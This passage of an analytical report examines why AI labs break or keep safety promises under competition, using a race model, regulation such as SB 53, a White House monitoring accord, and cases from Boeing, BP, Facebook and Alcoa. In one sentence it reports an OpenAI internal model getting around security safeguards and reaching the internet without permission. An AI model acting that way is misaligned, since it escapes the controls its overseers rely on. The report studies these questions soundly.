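They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing, at a cost of ε/n. The two balance when

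s = μ/(en),

and teams take full precautions if μ is at least en. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ at 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know all capabilities |
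|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information increases the danger. A team that knows it is weak has little chance of winning unless it gambles on safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams gamble, and a weak team rarely wins against many opponents. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

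The percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one prize and one winner, whereas several AI labs sell competing systems at once and get another chance every few months. This makes any single loss less serious, but it also means that the pressure never ends. The model's result about information suggests that publishing how capable each lab's systems are may intensify the race. Showing rivals that a lab is taking precautions might calm it, but the model cannot settle this because its teams choose their safety levels without seeing their rivals'.

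### What a lab leaves out of its sum

An example with invented figures shows how these pressures combine. A lab has promised to hold back a finished model until a safeguard is ready. The delay would cost it $2 billion, mostly because customers would switch to rivals. Keeping the promise would protect $0.5 billion of the lab's reputation, avoid $0.5 billion of its own expected losses from accidents, and avoid a $1 million fine. These benefits total $1.001 billion, so the lab would be $0.999 billion better off breaking the promise. The fine would have to be about a thousand times larger to change the decision.

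Now suppose rivals must wait too. Customers have no better alternative, so the delay costs the lab only $0.4 billion. The delay still saves the lab $1.001 billion, so the lab keeps its promise.

Neither calculation includes harm to people outside the lab. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" firms, which have too few assets to pay for all the damage they might cause. Suppose the delay lowers the chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point, and the lab has $100 billion to lose. The lab's expected saving is 0.005 × $100 billion, the $0.5 billion in its calculation. Everyone else's is 0.005 × $900 billion, or $4.5 billion. On these figures, the delay benefits society overall even if the lab waits alone. Part of the lab's $2 billion loss is also not a loss to society, since rivals would earn it.

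A rule that binds all the labs therefore solves only part of the problem. If a joint delay cost each lab $1.2 billion instead of $0.4 billion, every lab would prefer that nobody waited. The labs could then agree not to wait, and the public would still lose $4.5 billion of protection. Trout argues that markets do more to prevent accidents that hurt a firm's own customers than accidents that hurt strangers, and severe AI accidents would probably hurt many strangers.

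### When cooperation pays

In the race model, teams choose their safety levels separately. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield questioned whether labs have to behave this way in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They accepted that safety is a collective action problem but argued that labs can often solve such problems. A lab is more likely to cooperate if it trusts the others to do the same and would lose little if they didn't. It also helps if the labs would gain a lot from joint restraint, if cheating brings little advantage, and if all of them would suffer badly from everyone cutting corners.

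In the invented example, let *p* be the probability that rivals will wait if the lab does. The lab's expected cost of waiting is 0.4p + 2(1 − p) billion dollars, which is less than $1.001 billion when *p* is above about 62 percent. So the lab needs to be fairly confident that its rivals will wait, but not certain. This assumes that rivals would release their own models as soon as the lab broke its promise. If they would go on waiting, the lab could gain a head start by releasing early, and it would be more tempted to do so. Labs that agree to wait therefore need a way to notice when one of them stops waiting.

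Some labs already cooperate. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, mentions a trial in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and lists other options, such as sharing reports of accidents or agreeing to pause development if a model crosses a safety threshold. Joint testing takes few resources, and a lab loses little if its partner does less than it promised. A joint pause is much riskier for each lab, and it could also look like an agreement between competitors to limit output, which antitrust law restricts. Felstead argues that the possibility of legal action may deter labs even where they would have a good defence. In 2024, Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on what the law allows.

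### The race to the top

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues more optimistically in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can reward safety, an effect he calls the "Race to the Top". In his account, a lab that behaves responsibly attracts good staff, and rivals copy its practices to avoid losing recruits. Amodei writes that when people join because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

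This argument concerns the $0.5 billion reputation gain in the invented example. That gain would have to triple, to about $1.5 billion, for the lab to keep its promise alone. A gain that large may be realistic for an inexpensive practice that recruits can observe, such as publishing safety research. It is less plausible for a long delay, because some of the same recruits want to work on the best model.

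Amodei admits that staying in the lead gives a lab more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy therefore encourages rivals to race towards both safety and superintelligence, which is a bad trade-off if even the best lab's safety practices are inadequate. He also points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices whether or not they care about them.

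The evidence for the effect is mostly Amodei's own account, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. His account is at least consistent with events, since many companies published safety frameworks after the first few did so in 2023. But labs that copy a leader's stricter promises may also copy its looser ones. Anthropic relied on the collective action argument when it rewrote its promise to pause.

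### California's law and its fines

California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first US state law to turn labs' safety frameworks into legal duties. It requires developers to publish a safety framework and follow it if they train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

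In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public case by the attorney general would damage a lab's reputation more than the fine would hurt its finances. Even so, the fine is far too small to outweigh the cost of a delayed launch.

SB 53 also lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In terms of time inconsistency, this makes a change visible but not slow or difficult. Labs can further narrow their legal exposure by putting what the law requires into a separate compliance document, as Anthropic has done. The law is therefore strongest against a lab that leaves a promise in place but quietly ignores it.

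According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, New York law also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. Anthropic has proposed a federal law that would add requirements for regular risk reports and independent evaluators.

### A letter, a day of agreement and an accord

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown, and the letter did not bind any company. But it showed managers that many employees might support a delay, which could matter in an industry where skilled staff are scarce.

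On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads of rival labs supported it within nine hours: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX (which owns the lab xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Statements like these can raise the trust that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield considered important. But making them requires no sacrifice, so they are weak evidence that any lab will slow down.

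Amodei's essay made one specific promise, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, with desks, badges and company laptops, whether or not other labs did. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would do the same and did not need to wait for a new law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei had compared such evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replied that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. He also observed that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale, which went ahead in November. OpenAI postponed its own share sale, and Altman said the company had too much safety work to do.

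On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. Under its first two points, each company would set up controls to monitor its models during training and use, and would give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to bring in an independent outside auditor and to create a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text left open the possibility of turning these steps into law later.

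On 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that calls the accord nonbinding. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, and missing one would embarrass it in front of a government that buys AI and can restrict its export.

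However, none of the four steps requires a company to delay a model. The auditors also face the measurement problem that Holmström and Milgrom described, because confirming that a control exists is easier than confirming that it would catch a dangerous model. The companies also choose their own auditors. Studies of self-regulation in other industries give reason to doubt that such schemes work without penalties.

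### Amodei's proposals for a federal law

On 30 November Amodei set out what he thought a federal law should contain. Labs would have to assess the risks of a new model when they start training it or using it internally, because a model can be stolen or go wrong before any customer sees it. Government agencies, or private testers they license, would examine models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. Evaluators would work inside the labs with access similar to employees'.

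Amodei's other proposals would directly affect the speed of development. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one. This would slow AI-assisted research. The government would also be able to block a training run or a release. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, Amodei prefers limits based on a model's capabilities to limits on computing power, because capability limits let a lab continue once its safeguards are good enough. Parekh thinks the power to block training comes close to requiring a licence to train, and considers it the most far-reaching idea in Amodei's essay.

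These proposals closely match the invented example in which all labs must wait. Under a common waiting period, each lab loses less by delaying, and the power to stop a training run replaces a small fine with a measure no lab could treat as a business expense. Labs would also find the waiting period harder to rewrite than their own policies, since only lawmakers could change it. However, it would not bind labs in other countries, and Amodei conceded in September that democracies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

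On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs adopt shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence and raise them only after proving their safeguards. Parekh notes that they named no government role and no means of enforcement. Two weeks earlier, Leicht (2026) had complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knew what "pacing" would mean. Amodei's waiting period partly answers this complaint because it has a length and a starting point, but someone would still have to decide which models count as new and which research counts as improving the next one.

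### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established firms use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying the rules would impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small, specialised models that businesses are building. A simple calculation supports his point about fixed costs. If compliance cost $20 million a year, a firm with revenue of $100 million would spend a fifth of it, while Anthropic would take in that amount in under three hours.

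The objection fits some proposals better than others. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs, so a badly drafted law could hurt small firms, but lawmakers can avoid much of this harm with a size threshold, as California did. A waiting period for the most advanced models would fall mainly on the few labs that build them. A lab seeking protection would also want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei asked for neither, and in passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that states should be free to go further in most areas and that complying with the law should not protect a company from liability.

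A lab that wants to restrain itself is hard to distinguish from one that wants to restrain its competitors, because both would ask for rules that bind everyone. Sacks proposed a test in September. According to Berkowitz, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their appeals would prove to be a bid for regulatory capture or an election tactic.

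### What the promises have cost so far

Of these measures, only the state laws were binding by early December 2026. VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. The accord had required little of its signatories, since its first deadline had not yet passed and hiring an auditor is cheap for companies of this size.

The labs had given up more in steps they took on their own. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's safeguards and security. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got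 around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Both delays count against the simplest version of the race model, in which a lab that slows down alone only loses. They also partly meet Sacks's test, although OpenAI acted after an incident that it could hardly have ignored.

Anthropic has also decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry, and the company says it would accept that longer wait if its competitors had to wait too. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep pace with rivals. Caution about an untried rule could also explain part of it, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment that may be extended.

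## Case histories from other industries

AI labs have published safety frameworks only since 2023, so few of their promises have been severely tested. Companies in older industries have longer records, and some of their internal documents have become public through investigations or leaks. Boeing, BP and Facebook each compromised on a commitment when keeping it would have weakened what made them successful. At the aluminium producer Alcoa, worker safety and production improved together.

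### Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing had the usual safety commitments of an aircraft maker on the 737 MAX. It had to meet the safety rules of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator that certifies aircraft, and it had its own design requirements. The FAA relied on Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, to check designs on its behalf.

The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which followed an 18-month investigation. Democratic staff wrote it, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgements are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, presentations and executives.

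Boeing's strength was the 737, of which it had delivered more than 9,000 since 1967. Updating the 737 saved Boeing the cost of designing a new aircraft. Boeing also told airlines that their pilots could move to the newest version with little extra training, which saved the airlines money. Any change that made the new version fly differently put this advantage at risk.

In December 2010 Boeing's European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, promising that its new engines would cut fuel use by up to 15 percent. A month later, the head of Boeing's commercial aircraft division told employees that the company would probably respond with an entirely new aircraft. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. Within months, Boeing decided to put new engines on the 737 instead. One analyst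 estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with roughly $10 billion for a new design.

The engines were so large that Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings, which changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down automatically. One of Boeing's design objectives was that pilots of the previous 737 should need no simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price of each aircraft by at least $1 million if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more.

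This objective influenced several decisions. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Managers also rejected a computed airspeed display that Boeing had installed on its 787 aircraft, partly because it might have led to simulator training. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours, FAA officials who did not know about the redesign gave Boeing permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual.

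Boeing already had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator test in 2012, one of its pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated wrongly, and he described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. At least four authorised representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing replied that it had relied on accepted industry assumptions about how pilots react, and that it had no duty to share the result.

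The company rewarded people for what it could easily measure, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. It gave its technical pilots an award for developing training that needed no simulator, and it gave the chief project engineer restricted stock options for keeping to the schedule.

Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty reading from a single sensor set off MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the aircraft keep flying until the second crash. By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, and the company was recommending simulator training for every MAX pilot.

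The Southwest discount would have cost Boeing at most about $400 million, or 2 percent of that sum. A manager who put the chance of a disaster on this scale below 2 percent would therefore have found the gamble profitable, even without counting the training costs that Boeing saved its other customers.

A draft FAA review found that Boeing had complied with the regulations on MCAS. Boeing did break a rule on a smaller matter, an alert meant to warn pilots when two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 it learned that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. An authorised representative accepted a plan to wait until 2020 to fix it, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft without telling airlines about the fault. Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, but the head of the FAA later said it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design.

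### BP's output target

In August 2020 the British oil company BP promised to cut its oil and gas output by 40 percent from its 2019 level by 2030, although no law required it to. Morningstar's *BP to Slash Green Spending and Lift Oil and Gas Investment* traces the plan to Bernard Looney, then the chief executive, who had announced earlier that year that BP would aim for net zero emissions by 2050.

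The promise conflicted with BP's main strength, finding and producing oil and gas. That business was more profitable than wind and solar power, and BP had built up the fields, engineers and trading relationships for it over decades. BP had much less experience in wind and solar, where it faced competitors that did nothing else.

BP made the promise when the pandemic had pushed oil prices very low, so giving up future oil production looked cheap. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 sent prices up sharply. BP made record profits that year, but its shares lagged those of rivals that had stayed closer to oil and gas. According to AFP's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas* (2025), investors were pressing the company to raise its share price.

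BP produced about 2.6 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in 2019. In February 2023 it reduced its planned production cut to 25 percent, and in February 2025 it abandoned the cut and set a new goal.

| Date of announcement | Goal for 2030 (million barrels a day) | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | About 1.6 | −40% |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | −25% |
| February 2025 | 2.3 to 2.5 | −4% to −12% |

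In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP also announced that it was raising its investment in oil and gas to about $10 billion a year. Riviera reports that BP cut more than $5 billion a year from its planned spending on renewable and low-carbon energy.

The change had less effect on output than the headlines suggested. BP had dropped a planned reduction but was not starting a large expansion. It produced 2.36 million barrels a day in 2024, so the new goal left little room for growth (Argus Media, *BP raises oil and gas output goal in strategy reset*, 2025). Some of the new projects only replace output from ageing fields (Mainwaring, *BP returns to production growth*, 2025).

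Murray Auchincloss, Looney's successor, told investors that BP had gone "too far, too fast". Oil & Gas Journal's *bp sets new course* quotes the company's chair as saying that the new direction reflected significant changes in energy markets. This defence has some merit, because if BP produces less, other companies can supply much of the difference, and if it meets its target by selling fields, the buyers will probably keep pumping. But a promise to produce less oil matters most when oil is profitable, and BP weakened its promise after oil became profitable again. Kydland and Prescott's account of time inconsistency fits this well, except that BP had also learned something new about energy markets since making the promise.

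### Facebook's ranking change

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed, the stream of posts users see when they open the site, would rank posts to favour what the company called meaningful social interactions, or MSI, between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but that the time would be more valuable. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) used internal documents to describe what followed.

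Facebook's strength was predicting which posts would make people react. Its software used these predictions to hold users' attention, which the company sold to advertisers. Advertising brought in nearly all of its $86 billion in revenue in 2020.

Facebook was under competitive pressure because users were losing interest, though no single rival was the cause. Comments, likes and reshares fell through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave. Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the company quickly drew up the plan for the new ranking that December. Zuckerberg publicly explained the change in terms of well-being, while Facebook also cited the fall in engagement in memos and training videos. Both motives could be sincere. One employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

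To carry out the plan, Facebook needed a numerical measure of "meaningful". Its internal system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment or a reshare with text. It then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected. Without the multipliers, a pleasant post with 100 likes and two significant comments would score 160. A post that started an argument, with 20 likes, 20 angry emojis and 20 significant comments, would score 720.

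The change worked for Facebook's business. People spent less time on the site, as Zuckerberg had said they would, but the fall in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests. Users also found posts from close friends more trustworthy and more meaningful. But in a Facebook survey in the summer of 2018, many users felt that their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that negative posts had risen from 50 to 80 percent of its output because of the new ranking. Nieman Lab (2021) mentions a 2019 outside report that found the change had pushed up articles on divisive topics such as abortion and guns.

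Facebook employed an integrity team to deal with such problems. In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting the spread of posts that had passed through long chains of resharing. The team later focused on a part of the formula that promoted a post if the software predicted that people further down the chain would share or comment on it. In tests, weakening this part reduced false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook made this change for posts about civic matters and health.

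The team then asked to extend the fix to other subjects. Anna Stepanov, who presented the proposal to Zuckerberg, told colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but that Facebook would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI to improve users' well-being, and was now protecting it against changes that might have served their well-being better. About a year and a half later, after criticism of how people had used the site to dispute the 2020 election, Facebook began expanding tests of a similar change for political content.

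Facebook's spokesman answered that the ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. One of its vice-presidents said the company had an integrity team because people will find ways to exploit any ranking system. Warzel adds in *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us* that the feed before 2018 was also unhealthy, because it rewarded low-quality material that people watched passively and felt worse for watching. It is therefore easier to fault Facebook for rejecting a fix than for making the original change. AI labs face a similar difficulty when they train chatbots on users' approval, since an answer that people like may not be good for them.

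### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

When Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa, the largest American aluminium producer, in 1987, he told a meeting of investors that worker safety would be his priority and that his goal was zero injuries. According to Charles Duhigg's *The Power of Habit* (2012), one investment adviser left the meeting and told his clients to sell their shares.

O'Neill's promise relied on control over production processes, which the company needed anyway. In a plant full of molten metal and heavy machinery, an injury often means something has gone wrong with the process, such as a leak, a jam or an improvised repair. O'Neill required the head of each business unit to report every injury to him within 24 hours, with a plan to prevent it from happening again. To do this, managers had to hear quickly from the factory floor and understand why the process had failed. Workers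 could use the same channels to suggest ways of making better metal at lower cost.

In the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed, Russian producers sold large amounts of aluminium abroad and the price fell steeply. Alcoa made almost no profit in 1993, but O'Neill kept the safety programme.

In 1987 Alcoa recorded 1.86 injuries that caused lost workdays for every 100 workers. By 2000, when O'Neill retired as chairman, the rate had fallen 89 percent, to about 0.2. If injuries were random, a worker would have had about a 37 percent chance of at least one such injury in 25 years at the 1987 rate, and about a 5 percent chance at the 2000 rate. Duhigg reports that Alcoa's annual profit was five times larger by 2000 than before O'Neill arrived.

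There are good reasons to doubt that safety caused the profits. Alcoa grew much bigger in O'Neill's last years by buying two large competitors, Alumax and Reynolds Metals. Aluminium prices also recovered after governments agreed in 1994 that producers should cut output. Joseph Stiglitz, an economic adviser to President Clinton at the time, later criticised O'Neill for promoting what he considered a global cartel. So Alcoa got through its worst years partly because its competitors accepted limits on output too.

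The injury figures should also be read with care, because Alcoa was already safer than most of its industry in 1987, and injury rates fell across American business in the 1990s, though by much less. A company can also lower its count of lost workdays by giving injured people light duties, or by making them reluctant to report injuries. In 1996 workers from an Alcoa plant in Mexico told O'Neill at the shareholders' meeting that fumes had made people ill. He investigated and found that managers had not passed on what they knew. The reporting system had failed at that plant, but O'Neill enforced it by dismissing a senior executive, which was a real loss to the company.

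### Comparison with the four predictions

Theories of business strengths suggest that safety practices will grow if they use the same skills as the rest of the business. Alcoa fits this prediction well, but Boeing does not. Boeing's safety tests used the same engineers and simulators as the rest of the MAX programme, yet in 2012 the company cut 2,000 hours from electronics testing to save money. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours of flight test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator.

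The difference seems to be that O'Neill's investigations usually helped production, while Boeing's tests took time from a tight schedule. So shared skills are not enough, and the safety work also has to help the product, or at least not delay it. Many of an AI lab's tests for dangerous abilities are like Boeing's, because they take up the best engineers' time and delay releases.

The theories also predict that companies will reinterpret or rewrite costly promises before those promises bind. Boeing reinterpreted a requirement when it presented MCAS as part of an older system. BP rewrote its target seven years before the deadline and abandoned it five years before, but the target began to bind well before the deadline. Oil fields take years to develop, so to produce less in 2030, BP had to turn down profitable projects in the early 2020s. Labs that order compute years ahead are in a similar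 position, and may face the financial cost of a pause long before any model reaches a threshold.

Facebook's integrity team partly fits the prediction that separate safety units lose out when resources are scarce. The team lacked the authority to launch fixes that might reduce engagement, except on civic matters and health, where it got its way. The documents do not suggest that it lacked staff or computers. Boeing's authorised representatives had formal authority from the FAA but worked among colleagues with a schedule to meet. In a 2016 survey, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, although 90 percent felt comfortable raising it with their managers. For an AI lab, these cases suggest looking at both a safety team's budget and whether it can delay a release.

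There is less evidence on whether promises fail when nobody has practised keeping them. Airline pilots had no training for a failure of MCAS, and on a flight the day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit had to tell the crew how to switch off the motor that MCAS was driving. This fits the prediction, but lack of practice cannot explain why the FAA failed to ground the MAX after the first crash, because regulators had grounded the 787 over battery fires in 2013.

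### What case histories cannot show

Investigators study failures far more often than successes. Congress collected 600,000 pages about the 737 MAX because it crashed, while companies that quietly keep an expensive promise seldom attract a leak. This can make pressure look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 900 of 1,000 product programmes run under heavy schedule pressure, and 1 percent of programmes end in disaster with or without that pressure. Nine of the ten disasters would happen under pressure, although pressure caused none of them. The Alcoa case has the opposite problem, because writers chose it for its success. Statistical studies avoid some of this bias by including companies with unremarkable results.

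Even within Boeing, the link between competition and failure is less clear than the MAX story suggests. The 787 was an entirely new design, begun well before Airbus launched the A320neo. Investigators still found flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight behind its battery fires, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure saw parallels with the MAX. Boeing's problems may therefore have had older causes, such as the cultural change that many employees traced to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas. Competition from the A320neo could have worsened these problems without causing them.

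People who know how a case ended also tend to read motives into it. In 2016 a Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation of MCAS was a safety issue, and a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", apart from a risk that a pilot might fight the system and end up badly out of trim. After two crashes the reply looks like negligence, but it may have been an honest technical judgement. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign of MCAS with the removal of MCAS from the manual. The Facebook memo also leaves motives uncertain, because it is one employee's account of what Zuckerberg said in a meeting. Hagey and Horwitz also quote a former employee who thought Facebook had meant well but had become too complex to foresee how the change might backfire.

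Companies are right to drop some commitments, because a target can turn out to be harmful or pointless, or the conditions that justified it can change. BP's defenders say this about its output cut, and nobody can prove them wrong from the records, which don't show what BP would have done if oil prices had stayed low. A company that drops a target but still shares the original aim will usually look for a better way to reach it. BP reduced its spending on low-carbon energy when it dropped the cut, so it seems to have given up part of the aim too. Its executives could still answer that the low-carbon projects were earning too little to be worth the money.

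## Statistical studies of firms under pressure

Economists and management scholars have compared thousands of ordinary firms to see what happens to safety when money is short or competitors are close. The main difficulty is separating the effects of pressure from those of other differences between firms. A factory with heavy debts may also have old machines or poor managers, and either could lead to injuries.

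### Competition among vehicle inspectors

In New York State, private businesses test cars' emissions at a price the state fixes, about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Testing stations therefore cannot compete on price, and most drivers want a pass. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Since most stations also repair cars, failing a car can cost a station far more than the test fee.

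Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, used 28 million vehicle tests from 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010 to find out whether stations with more competitors were more lenient. They compared pass rates by the number of competitors within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks), allowing for each car's make, model, age and mileage and for the neighbourhood and year. The pass rate was 0.089 percentage points higher for each additional competitor. Only 7 percent of cars fail, so this is about one in every 80 cars that would otherwise have failed. Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 cars passed over the four years because stations had local competitors.

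Neighbourhoods crowded with stations might have higher pass rates for reasons other than cheating, so the researchers also looked at groups of cars and stations for which competition should matter more or less. A mechanic can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test. This also resets several of the car's self-checks, which the car completes only after some driving. The rules let cars from model years 1996 to 2000 take the test with two checks incomplete, but allow newer cars only one, so the trick is harder to use on newer cars.

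| Group | Change in pass rate per extra neighbour (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cars from model years 1996–2000 | +0.254 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | About 0 |
| Stations open for more than a year | +0.073 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.293 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.107 |
| Luxury cars | No clear effect |

These patterns are hard to explain unless stations were cheating. New stations badly need customers, since 40 percent of them stop testing within a year, and owners of luxury cars rarely switch stations. The leniency persisted even though the state inspected stations regularly. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits and revoked or suspended the licences of 175 stations.

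As a check, Bennett and colleagues looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars and utility vans, and so have no customers to lose. They expected the number of neighbouring stations to make no difference to these, but pass rates fell by about 0.8 percentage points per neighbour, which competition does not explain. They also concede that they cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

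Carmakers seem to respond to competition similarly. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* reports that researchers using on-road measurements found that fierce competition led to more cheating on emissions. They measured competition by each company's market share and by how many similar models buyers could choose from.

However, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* describes a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have lower injury rates. Firms that misbehaved did worse in their markets afterwards, but the effect was significant only where they faced competition. The two sets of results are compatible if competition makes firms more responsive to what their customers want. Drivers wanted lenient tests, whereas customers who dislike a supplier's misconduct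 can punish it only if they can switch to another.

### Earnings targets and shortages of money

Firms also come under pressure from investors and lenders. A company that earns slightly less than stock market analysts forecast can lose much of its market value in a day, so its managers may cut costs or speed up work to avoid falling short. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) tested whether workers get hurt as a result. The study used more than 35,000 annual workplace records from 868 American firms between 2002 and 2011, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*.

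Caskey and Ozel focused on firms that met earnings forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents, because earlier research had found that such firms often manipulate their earnings. The median workplace in these firms had 4.24 injuries per 100 workers, compared with 3.69 in the others. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they put the difference in injury rates at roughly 12 percent. Injuries were higher where these firms had cut discretionary spending or got more output from each worker. Discretionary spending is only a rough substitute for safety spending, which firms do not publish.

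The main weakness is that narrowly meeting a forecast is an indirect sign of pressure. A firm that just missed its forecast was probably under as much pressure, yet it counts in the comparison group, so the true effect could be larger than 12 percent. It could also be smaller, because managers who push for the last two cents of earnings may be careless about safety all year round.

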